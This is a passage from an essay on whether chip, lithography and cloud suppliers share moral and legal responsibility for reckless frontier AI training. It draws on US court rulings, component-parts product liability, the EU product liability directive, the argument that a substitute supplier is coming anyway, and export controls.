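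But the justices said the result could differ if a provider supplied a routine service in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous. Their example was the mail-order morphine company in *Direct Sales*.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) concerned an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that someone was using a customer's connection to share music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for this and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

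In March, all nine justices sided with Cox. Seven of them held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement is not enough to make it liable. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) says this seems to abandon a standard that lower courts had used for over 50 years, under which a company could be liable if it knew about the infringement and contributed materially to it.

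The comparison with unpaid bills is a little unfair to Cox, because a company knows for certain who hasn't paid, while a notice about pirated music identifies only a connection, which a whole household or coffee shop may share. Cox also claimed that its warnings and suspensions ended 98 percent of the infringement it was told about.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, because the music companies couldn't prove that it meant to help with piracy. But she thought the majority's rule was far too generous. Her example was a customer who tells a provider he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company dropped him for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider could safely sign him up. Similarly, a lab might tell a cloud operator that it needs 100,000 accelerators because its last host dropped it for skipping safety tests. A court that applied the Cox rule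 to AI would not hold the operator liable for supplying them, though hardly anyone would think the operator had behaved well.

The third case came closer to one about a supplier that builds for a particular customer. Members of Falun Gong, a Chinese religious movement, sued the network equipment maker Cisco for helping the Chinese government find and persecute them. According to Oyez, an archive of Supreme Court cases, they alleged that Cisco developed software and hardware for a surveillance system called the Golden Shield and trained and supported Chinese security officers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. Cisco has denied customizing its products for repression,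 and the case never went to trial.

Cisco won *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* in the U.S. Supreme Court in June 2026. Six justices held that courts can't create new rights to sue over violations of international law; only Congress can. The court also held that a separate law on torture victims doesn't cover people who merely help a torturer. The title of the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* suggests that its author expects the decision to give American technology companies more freedom. But the court did not find that Cisco's alleged help was innocent, so a chip or cloud company that cites the case as proof that suppliers do nothing wrong has misread it.

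Of the three cases, *Taamneh* is the most useful for thinking about moral responsibility, because the court based its reasoning on what it means to take part in someone else's wrong. The other two depended heavily on the limits of copyright law and the powers of American judges.

### A data center for one lab

A data center built for one lab isn't tailored in the sense that mattered in Cox. The New Carlisle data center has plenty of innocent uses, since it can run chatbots and help design drugs as well as train frontier models. But it does look like special treatment, because Amazon worked with Anthropic on the cluster rather than simply offering it to the public.

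Tailoring a service to a customer is different from tailoring it to wrongdoing. A locksmith does nothing wrong by cutting a key to a customer's own front door, even though the key is useful only to that customer. A key to the neighbor's door, cut for the same customer, is tailored to wrongdoing. Most of New Carlisle's special features are like the first key. Cooling, wiring and a fast network between the buildings make training possible, whether the training is careful or reckless.

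But a company that builds a data center for one lab can't make the excuses that protected Twitter and Cox. It chose this customer, knows roughly what the customer will do, and spends months agreeing on the design, so it has plenty of chances to ask about safeguards before construction starts. Amazon could hardly say afterwards that Anthropic was just one user among millions. I&M may have to build lines and substations that serve only this site, but that doesn't show it chose to join the project, because the law would require it to do much the same for any customer of that size.

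A data-center builder that designed out a safeguard at a lab's request would be close to tailoring its work to a customer's wrongdoing. Suppose a lab wanted a cluster whose operator couldn't halt a run, or whose usage records an auditor could never see, just to avoid interference. A cloud operator that agreed would be supplying something specifically suited to recklessness, and it could no longer claim to be neutral.

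## What does product liability law say about makers of parts?

Product liability law decides who pays when a product injures someone. Here too, it matters how closely a supplier tailors its work to one customer. A company that sells a sound part for someone else's dangerous machine usually owes the victim nothing, but it may have to pay if it helped design the machine around the part. American lawyers call this the component-parts doctrine.

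Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997), which updates the *Restatement (Second)* in this area, makes the seller of a component liable for harm caused by the finished product in two situations:

- The component was defective, and its defect caused the harm.
- The seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

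The Tennessee Supreme Court's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) arose from an accident at a microwave oven factory in Memphis. Davis was reaching into a metal press to remove scrap when a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light curtain, which stops the machine when something interrupts its beam. But another company had designed the line to the factory owner's specifications and put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the curtain switched off. The federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu because the press had been safe when Komatsu sold it. An appeals court then asked the Tennessee court whether state law included the component-parts doctrine. The Tennessee court said it did, and that every court to consider the doctrine had adopted it.

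Under an official comment on section 5, a seller substantially participates if it designs a part specifically for the buyer's product, helps modify the product to accept the part, or plays a large role in choosing which part to use. Making a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it isn't enough.

Courts protect part makers because part makers don't control what a buyer builds and usually know less about it than the buyer does. If they were liable, they would have to hire experts in every customer's business to check its designs. The cost of those experts is a weaker excuse for ASML and Nvidia than for most part makers, because each relies on a few large buyers that it already knows well.

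### Teflon in the jaw

The Eighth Circuit's *In re TMJ Implants* (1996) was an important victory for suppliers. It combined about 280 lawsuits over implants for the temporomandibular joint (TMJ), which connects the jaw to the skull. Vitek made the implants partly from Teflon it bought from DuPont. The Teflon broke into particles under the pressure of the jaw and damaged the surrounding bone. Vitek went bankrupt, so the patients sued DuPont.

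DuPont had known about the danger. In 1967 it warned the hospital where Vitek's founder, Charles Homsy, worked that it didn't make Teflon for medical use, and it mentioned published reports that pure Teflon implants tended to disintegrate in weight-bearing joints. DuPont made the hospital sign a statement that it would rely on its own medical judgment. Homsy replied that his research had solved the earlier problems, and DuPont agreed to supply him. American regulators allowed the implants onto the market in 1983 and ordered them off in 1991.

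The court ruled for DuPont. Teflon film has many safe uses, Vitek alone had decided to put it in jaws, and DuPont had no control over the implant's design or testing. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon, so making DuPont insure every implant would have been a huge burden for such a small sale. The court also held that it didn't matter whether DuPont could have foreseen the danger, because a supplier that had to act on every warning sign would constantly be second-guessing its customers.

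Judge Heaney dissented. He agreed that suppliers shouldn't have to research every possible use of their products, but he thought there was enough evidence for a jury to find that DuPont knew Vitek would put Teflon in jaws, and knew that it could break up there however Vitek designed the implant. In his view, a supplier that knows both things can't escape liability.

Heaney's view is more convincing as a moral judgment. The cost of researching thousands of uses is a good reason not to require the research, but it doesn't excuse a company that already knows what the research would show. The argument about a few cents' worth of material also gives Nvidia little defense, because its accelerators are one of the largest costs of a cluster.

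In 1998 the U.S. Congress passed a law to protect suppliers of materials for medical implants, except negligent ones. Congress explained that a shortage of materials threatened the supply of lifesaving devices. That is a sensible reason, because patients would suffer if every supplier stopped selling to implant makers. But it concerns future patients, so it is little help in judging whether DuPont treated earlier patients well.

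### Asbestos on Navy ships

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Several companies had made pumps, turbines and blowers for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly, but the companies often delivered it as "bare metal" and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans who had served on the ships developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers for failing to warn of the danger.

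The lower court had held that a manufacturer could be liable if it could foresee that someone would use its product with asbestos. All nine justices thought this went too far, because companies would have to imagine and warn about endless combinations of products. But six of them also rejected the manufacturers' argument that they never have to warn about parts someone else adds. Under the majority's rule, a manufacturer must warn if:

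- its product requires the part,
- it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and
- it has no reason to think that users will realize this.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, asked whether someone who sells hot dog buns would also have to warn about processed meat. He suspected that the majority was influenced by who could still pay damages, since the asbestos makers were bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune from suit. The ruling applies only to maritime law, so courts may still accept the bare-metal defense in other cases.

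*DeVries* is about companies whose equipment needed a dangerous addition made by someone else. The court thought these companies usually knew more about the combined product than the part makers did, but it left open whether a part maker might sometimes have to warn too. An accelerator resembles the equipment in that it does nothing until somebody adds software, but it doesn't require a frontier training run, since it works just as well for forecasting the weather. The labs also already know that frontier models may be dangerous, so Nvidia would have little to warn them about.

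A warning wouldn't do much for the public either. A sailor who knew about the asbestos could have worn a mask, but someone who learns that a lab is training a model recklessly has no similar protection. If suppliers should warn anyone, it is probably a government that could intervene.

### Is a chip part of a model?

The table below applies section 5 to four AI products. The last column is a guess about how an American court would reason if one of them contributed to an injury.

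| Product | Supplier's part in the next product's design | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machine | ASML helps chipmakers use the machine but doesn't design their chips | Not liable, unless a fault in the machine causes the harm |
| Foundry wafer | TSMC makes it to the customer's design | Not liable, unless a manufacturing fault causes the harm |
| Standard GPU | Nvidia sells it for many uses and often gives technical advice | Probably not liable |
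| Cluster designed by a chip firm and a lab | Substantial | Possibly liable, if the joint design made the cluster unsafe |

Strictly speaking, some of these products aren't components. Komatsu's press was a component of the Memphis factory's production line but not of the microwave ovens. A wafer becomes part of an accelerator, which becomes part of a cluster, but ASML's machine doesn't become part of the wafer. The cluster doesn't become part of the model either, since a finished model is a set of files that its developer can copy to another company's chips.

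So section 5 mainly covers harm caused by a defective cluster, such as a fire, but people who fear a catastrophe worry about the model. A court would probably still protect suppliers from claims over the model, because the reasons for protecting part makers also apply to toolmakers.

The excuse for technical advice would help Nvidia more in court than morally, because on Kutz's view its engineers' work on labs' software can still count as taking part.

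### Designing a cluster together

Chip companies, clouds and labs design hardware together. In 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built with OpenAI, for OpenAI's exclusive use in training its models. In November 2024, Anthropic announced that it was working with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, on future generations of the Trainium accelerator. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of accelerators that OpenAI would design and Broadcom would help develop and deploy.

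These projects differ in who helps whom. When Anthropic advises Amazon on Trainium, the customer is helping to design the part, which section 5 doesn't address. Amazon's work on a whole cluster for Anthropic is much closer to substantial participation. Broadcom could argue that it was only building what OpenAI had designed, but that argument would be less persuasive if Broadcom had also helped to choose the networking and other parts of the system.

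Even a supplier that participates substantially in integrating its part is liable only if the integration made the product defective. If a model is dangerous because of the data the lab used, and the cluster worked as it should, the company that helped design the cluster would probably not be liable. But if the lab and the company designed the cluster without an independent way to stop a run, and a dangerous run continued because nobody could stop it, a victim could plausibly blame the joint design.

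### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies first sell or put into service in the EU from 9 December 2026. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government expected its version of the rules to cover makers of AI systems.

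A component can be a physical item, software, a raw material or a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A cloud service that runs a finished model might therefore count as a component of the model. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker, provided the product's maker installed the component or agreed to its use.

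A component maker has a defense if it can prove that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's maker. TSMC, which manufactures other companies' designs, could use this defense if an Nvidia accelerator were defective because of Nvidia's design. The directive has no separate rule for a company that helps to integrate a sound part. However, it defines a manufacturer as anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product", so a chip company that designed a cluster jointly with a lab might count as one of the cluster's manufacturers.

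The directive also limits an excuse like Hart and Honoré's. A company's liability isn't reduced when a defect in its product and a third party's act together cause the damage. For example, the maker of a defective model couldn't pay a victim less because a criminal had exploited the defect.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until national law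 gives effect to it, so victims in late countries may have to rely on older rules at first.

Germany has also gone further than the directive on evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order suppliers and service providers to disclose evidence even when they are not being sued. A cloud operator's records could therefore help someone sue a lab, though the operator may refuse to reveal trade secrets.

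The EU had planned a second law specifically on AI liability. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). By October 2026, European lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Before anyone is hurt

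Under the directive, a person can claim for death, physical or psychological injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for having been exposed to a risk. If a lab trains a model recklessly but causes none of these harms, nobody has a claim under the directive, although the lab may have wronged everyone it endangered.

A lab also has a defense if it can prove that it never put the model on the market or into service. This defense could cover a model that causes harm during training. A dangerous model also isn't necessarily defective, since it might work exactly as its developer intended.

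The threat of paying compensation could still make companies careful in advance, but it works badly for catastrophes because no company can pay for one. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, and the lab has assets of $500 billion:

Expected damage = $50 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $50 billion

Most the lab can expect to pay = $500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million

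The lab would take account of only 1 percent of the damage it risks. If its suppliers were also liable and had another $5 trillion between them, the figure would rise to 11 percent. That is a reason to consider making suppliers pay, but it depends on how much money they have rather than how badly they behaved. There might also be no working courts to hear lawsuits after a catastrophe.

Some reasons for not making suppliers pay also have little to do with blame. The official comment on section 5 calls it "unjust and inefficient" to hold a supplier liable just because a buyer used a sound part badly. If it is unjust, that matters morally as well as legally. But a rule can be efficient, saving courts and companies much trouble, and still excuse someone who behaved badly. A court also has to decide whether a supplier must pay for a whole disaster, while a moral duty may require only asking a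 question.

DuPont warned its customer and made the customer acknowledge the warning, and regulators later reviewed the implants and allowed them onto the market. DuPont therefore had some reason to think that experts had considered the danger, even if it should have stopped selling sooner. A chip company that supplies a frontier training run currently has no similar American approval to point to, so it has less reason to leave safety to somebody else.

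## Does a supplier's responsibility shrink if a substitute is on the way?

A supplier that can't leave safety to a regulator might still say that refusing to sell is pointless because a competitor will soon offer the same product. Only ASML sells EUV machines today, but China is trying to build them, and TSMC and Nvidia have competitors. How good the excuse is depends on how soon substitutes will arrive and what the supplier could achieve before then.

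### How firmly each chokepoint holds

Fortune (2024) reported that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thought China would struggle to recreate EUV machines. In February 2025 he estimated a gap of 10 to 15 years (DIGITIMES, *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap*), and that April he said China would need "many, many years" (Modern Diplomacy, *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*). By then the team in Shenzhen had finished its prototype, though Reuters didn't reveal this until December. The prototype shows how easily an outsider can miss a secret state project, but it doesn't refute Fouquet, because it hasn't made a chip.

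The CSET brief that predicted China would fail within a decade came out in December 2019, so its forecast runs to the end of 2029. It covered both EUV and older lithography, and China has made more progress on the older kind. In July 2026 a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, began producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by shining the light through a layer of water. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports a plan to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* reports that ASML shipped 131 such machines in 2025. The Chinese machines still need testing in factories.

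CSET's prediction that China wouldn't have a *competitive* lithography industry still looks likely to be right. One of CSET's reasons, a shortage of skilled workers in China, seems less convincing now that former ASML engineers have helped build a Chinese EUV prototype.

Chinese forecasts deserve caution too. The startup Langdao Silex expects to commercialize its 15-watt EUV light source in three to five years. Tom's Hardware notes that ASML and Cymer took about six years to get from 11 watts to between 125 and 150, and that a light source is only one part of the machine. Two Korean professors quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) suspect that China publicizes its prototypes to persuade the US to ease its restrictions, or to justify state funding. One of them says that China announced an older type of lithography machine years ago, and that he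 has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

A Huawei executive confirmed in October that China is developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Huawei is also trying to reduce its need for EUV by rearranging its circuits to shorten the paths that signals travel. By 2031 it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process, which would be more advanced than anything on sale today. If this worked without EUV, ASML's monopoly would matter less even if nobody copied its machine.

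In the United States, the startup Substrate raised $100 million in 2025 to print chips with X-rays and hoped to start production in 2028. Another startup, xLight, is developing a more powerful light source for ASML's own machines, so its success would probably strengthen ASML's position. ASML's customers have little choice in the short term. ASML warned in October that it won't be able to meet all their demand in 2027 or 2028, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa îngrijorează*.

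TSMC's position may even have become stronger. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) put TSMC's share of the foundry market at around 60 percent, and TrendForce put it at 72.5 percent a year later, though the two may measure the market differently. Samsung's best prospect is a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla until 2033, and Intel plans to offer its new packaging process from 2027. Samsung and Intel both buy their EUV machines from ASML, however, so their success would reduce dependence on TSMC but not on ASML.

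Nvidia is easier to replace than TSMC or ASML. Google already trains Gemini on its own chips, and Anthropic has committed more than $200 billion to Google's and Amazon's clouds. In May 2026, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "largely" handed China's market for AI chips to Huawei. A lab can therefore train without Nvidia now, if it can get enough other chips. But TSMC also makes Google's and Amazon's AI chips, so a lab that switches to them still depends on TSMC and ASML.

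### If I don't do it, somebody else will

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else will do it anyway from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later have moral qualms, so the next time each takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. No bandit now noticeably affects any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny harm counts as a fraction of the total harm rather than as zero. By the same reasoning, if a delay of several years would make the world safer, a supplier can't dismiss a delay of one month as worthless.

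Glover took the excuse that refusing makes no difference more seriously when somebody else really would do exactly the same thing, because refusing then doesn't prevent even a small part of the harm. He judged actions largely by their consequences, so in such cases he looked for side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for other people.

Bernard Williams thought that the morality of an act depends on more than its consequences. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), he imagined George, a chemist with small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him work at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but his colleague answers that the research will go on without him, and that the man who will otherwise get the job is likely to pursue it with more zeal. A utilitarian would apparently have to tell him to accept.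 Williams disagreed, because he thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that treating George's deepest commitments as one more item to add up misunderstands what they are.

Critics replied that George would be putting his own moral purity ahead of the weapons' victims. Williams answered in a later essay that a person who refuses, like George, may be thinking about what the weapons do and not about his own purity.

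George's case fits an engineer at ASML better than it fits ASML itself. If she resigns over frontier training, ASML can hire another engineer within months, so she is in George's position. But if ASML refused to sell, nobody could take its place for years, so the company can't use her excuse that someone else would soon do the work.

Someone who lends a burglar tools shares in the burglary even if someone else would have lent them. But most uses of a supplier's chips are harmless, so refusing to sell them has real drawbacks, which may not be justified if the refusal achieves nothing. The prospect of a substitute therefore bears more on whether refusing is wise than on whether the supplier shares in the wrong if it sells.

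The excuse does change how people behave. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech offered participants €10 to agree to have a mouse killed. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, without knowing what the rest would choose, and all eight mice died if any member took the money. A significantly larger share of people took the money in the groups.

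It's easy to see why. If each of the other seven has an even chance of taking the money, the chance that all of them refuse is:

(1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%

Refusing would almost certainly cost a person €10 and save no mice. But if all eight people reason this way, the mice die and each person can blame the other seven. The experiment shows that people find this excuse tempting, but it doesn't show that the excuse is a good one.

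In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that participants used the replacement excuse only when there was no clear social norm against the selfish choice. The chip industry currently has no norm against supplying reckless training runs, so we should expect its executives to find the excuse persuasive. If one supplier refused early, or even just publicly asked for safeguards, it might help create such a norm, which is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind.

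### What a delay is worth

George's replacement can start work straight away, but ASML's might arrive in 2030, or after 2036. How long a refusal would delay new machines depends on that date. Suppose a single supplier could stop all sales of new machines, and a rival is equally likely to have its own ready in four years or in eight. If the supplier refuses now, it delays new machines by four or eight years, an average of six. If it waits three years before refusing, the delay is only one or five years, an average of three.

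However, a refusal may also make the rival work faster. The table shows what happens if it halves whatever development time is left.

| When the supplier refuses | Effect on the rival | Delay if the rival needed 4 years | Delay if it needed 8 | Average delay | Chance of at least 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | None | 4 | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| In three years | None | 1 | 5 | 3 | 50% |
| Now | Halves the time left | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
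| In three years | Halves the time left | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0% |

In this example, provoking the rival shortens the delay a refusal causes by as much as waiting three years would. But that isn't a reason to wait, because a later refusal would provoke the rival too, and would then cause a delay of only a year and a half.

The last column may matter more than the average. If governments needed three years to set up proper oversight of frontier training, an immediate refusal that didn't provoke the rival would certainly give them enough time. If the supplier delayed its refusal or provoked the rival, governments might not have enough time, and if it did both, they certainly wouldn't. Even eight years might not make anyone safer if governments did nothing with the time.

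A complete refusal to sell is an extreme case, and labs would still have the chips they already own. But the same reasoning applies to milder uses of leverage. ASML can ask TSMC for safety terms because TSMC has nowhere else to buy EUV machines. A rival would weaken that leverage, so if ASML thinks one is coming, it has a reason to ask sooner.

A future substitute also can't make ASML less necessary to training runs that happen before it arrives. If a lab trains a model in 2028 on chips that only ASML's machines could have printed, that run depended on ASML, whatever China achieves in 2030. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Billy's accurate throw could reduce Suzy's responsibility for breaking the bottle only because he already had a rock when she threw hers.

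A Chinese lithography machine may also never be a substitute for the customers who matter most here. It would presumably go to Chinese chipmakers, not to TSMC, so it wouldn't help an American lab train anything. ASML would become less essential to whether anyone in the world can train a frontier model, but OpenAI's next model would depend on ASML as much as before.

The example leaves out the harm a rival could do by arriving early. If the supplier's refusal brings the rival to market in year four instead of year eight, the rival gains four more years of sales. That could make things worse if the rival cares less about safety than the original supplier did. ASML's own argument about China is mostly about this danger.

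### Selling older machines to prevent a rival

ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, but it sells older DUV machines there. A US bill, the MATCH Act, would block more of these sales and the servicing of machines already in Chinese factories. Fouquet, ASML's CEO, argues that this would only encourage China to build its own machines. In May 2026 he compared China to someone left in a desert without food, and asked "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" He added that the machines ASML sells to China use technology from 2015. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting this argument, relayed his remarks from a Reuters interview in *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made the same case in October, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China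 counterproductive* (2026).

We can read this as a moral argument. While ASML is the only source of EUV machines, governments that want to control dangerous AI training have one company to regulate, and a Chinese rival would end that. If selling older machines keeps China from developing newer ones, then the sales protect everybody, and refusing on principle could do harm. In effect, ASML is making the same argument as George's older colleague, that if you refuse, someone worse will do the work.

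ASML also has a lot of money at stake. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that China provided 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, and that Dassen thinks a full ban on servicing there could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent. ASML would profit from the absence of a rival even if frontier AI were completely safe. That is a reason not to accept the argument on ASML's word, though it doesn't make the argument false.

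Some of the evidence supports ASML. Aishengna dates from August 2023, less than a year after the US imposed sweeping controls on chip technology. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher quoted by Sterling, said the controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography." A chipmaker would normally reject a slower, less reliable machine, but may accept one if the US government could cut off the alternative.

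However, China wanted its own chip industry before most of the controls existed. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* traces the effort to a ten-year plan from 2015 and quotes an analyst who says Beijing can keep funding its chipmakers without worrying about returns. Because the effort doesn't have to make a profit, it is hard to discourage by selling the chipmakers' customers better products.

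The timing is also awkward for ASML. China was buying a third of ASML's output in 2025, when the Shenzhen team finished its EUV prototype and a Chinese startup began testing a DUV machine. If sales of older machines prevent rivals, they should have had some effect by then. ASML could reply that this isn't a fair test because China was already preparing for the next ban. That may be true, but then it is hard to see how more sales would help while the threat of a ban remains. Van der Lugt thinks Chinese companies have already stopped trusting Dutch technology in the long run.

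Older ASML machines may even have helped the rival. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* reports that parts from these machines, bought on secondary markets, made the EUV prototype possible. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* describes buyers using middlemen to hide where the parts were going. ASML didn't sell parts for this purpose, but others can later take apart any machine it sells.

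Older machines also matter to AI, although in 2024 Fouquet described China's focus on mainstream chips as "very different from AI," according to BNN Bloomberg's *ASML chief sees US pressure building for more China restrictions* (2024). The Chinese foundry SMIC uses DUV machines to make 7-nanometer chips, including Huawei's AI accelerators, by exposing the same layer repeatedly. This method is expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which it needs about 19 masks, while a similar process with EUV needs about 10. It also cites an estimate that SMIC's chips have around twice as many defects as TSMC's.

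ASML is probably right that tighter controls give China more reason to hurry. The evidence that its sales prevent a rival is much weaker, and the sales might only delay one. Anyone defending the sales on moral grounds would have to weigh that uncertain delay against the AI chips the machines produce now.

ASML could show that it makes this argument sincerely by treating AI accelerators differently from other chips. According to IO+, yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The company could ask its Chinese customers which machines make accelerators and set conditions for servicing those machines. If most of its Chinese business really has nothing to do with AI, it would lose little of the revenue it is trying to protect.

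## Does obeying export controls discharge a supplier's own duties?

A company that doesn't want to set its own safety conditions can leave the decision to governments and obey the law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took this position before a US Senate committee on December 3, 2026. He wrote in his testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully."

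Export controls are laws that restrict which products companies may send to which foreign buyers. A supplier clearly ought to obey them, but whether it owes anything more depends partly on what the laws cover.

### What the controls cover

ASML needs government approval to export EUV machines. The Netherlands also requires export licenses for some of ASML's older immersion machines, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

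The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since August 2022, but it licenses sales of some weaker ones. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 879,000 of these to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, according to Business Today.

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in another country. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS, had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of the capacity in Johor, a data-center hub in Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American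 chip technology*.

The remote-access rule of November 19, 2026 restricts this. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that BIS uses for chips:

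Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Roughly 750 H100s therefore reach the threshold, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also reports. The rule covers chips already installed abroad if the data center starts using them for such customers. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

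The law is not fully settled. BIS had supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill, so WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. A company that wants only to comply may therefore have trouble working out what the law requires.

### The case for leaving it to governments

Governments can find out things that companies can't, because they have intelligence agencies and can search buildings and compel people to answer questions. Huang told the senators he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling." Nvidia can check a customer's paperwork, but it can't intercept the messages of someone who plans to forge it.

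Governments also have a better claim than suppliers to make these decisions. Whether China has advanced chips affects war, trade and diplomacy, and voters can remove a government that gets it wrong, but they can't remove Nvidia's board.

A government can also bind every competitor at once, which the memory makers can't safely do by agreement. If Nvidia alone refuses a type of customer, AMD may sell to those customers instead. A company that goes further than the law may therefore lose sales without making anybody safer.

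These are good reasons for a company not to override a government that has examined a question and answered it. They are weaker when parts of the government disagree, because a chipmaker that defers to the Commerce Department is then deferring to only one side. Commerce approved some chip sales to companies that the Defense Department had designated as Chinese military companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports about a suspected smuggler, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026).

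Companies also help write the rules they promise to follow. Huang has campaigned against restrictions on selling chips to China, arguing that they strengthen Chinese chipmakers. He is entitled to argue this, and he may be right. But a company that has lobbied for a looser rule can't treat that rule as an independent judgment.

### What the law required in the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought chips from Nvidia. US officials suspect it of getting around export controls to supply large numbers of those chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents inspected Megaspeed's Singapore premises. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

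The US government has confirmed that much, but the smuggling is still an allegation. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about its server purchases. Authorities there questioned a Megaspeed executive last year but didn't find enough evidence to charge her. No court seems to have found that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

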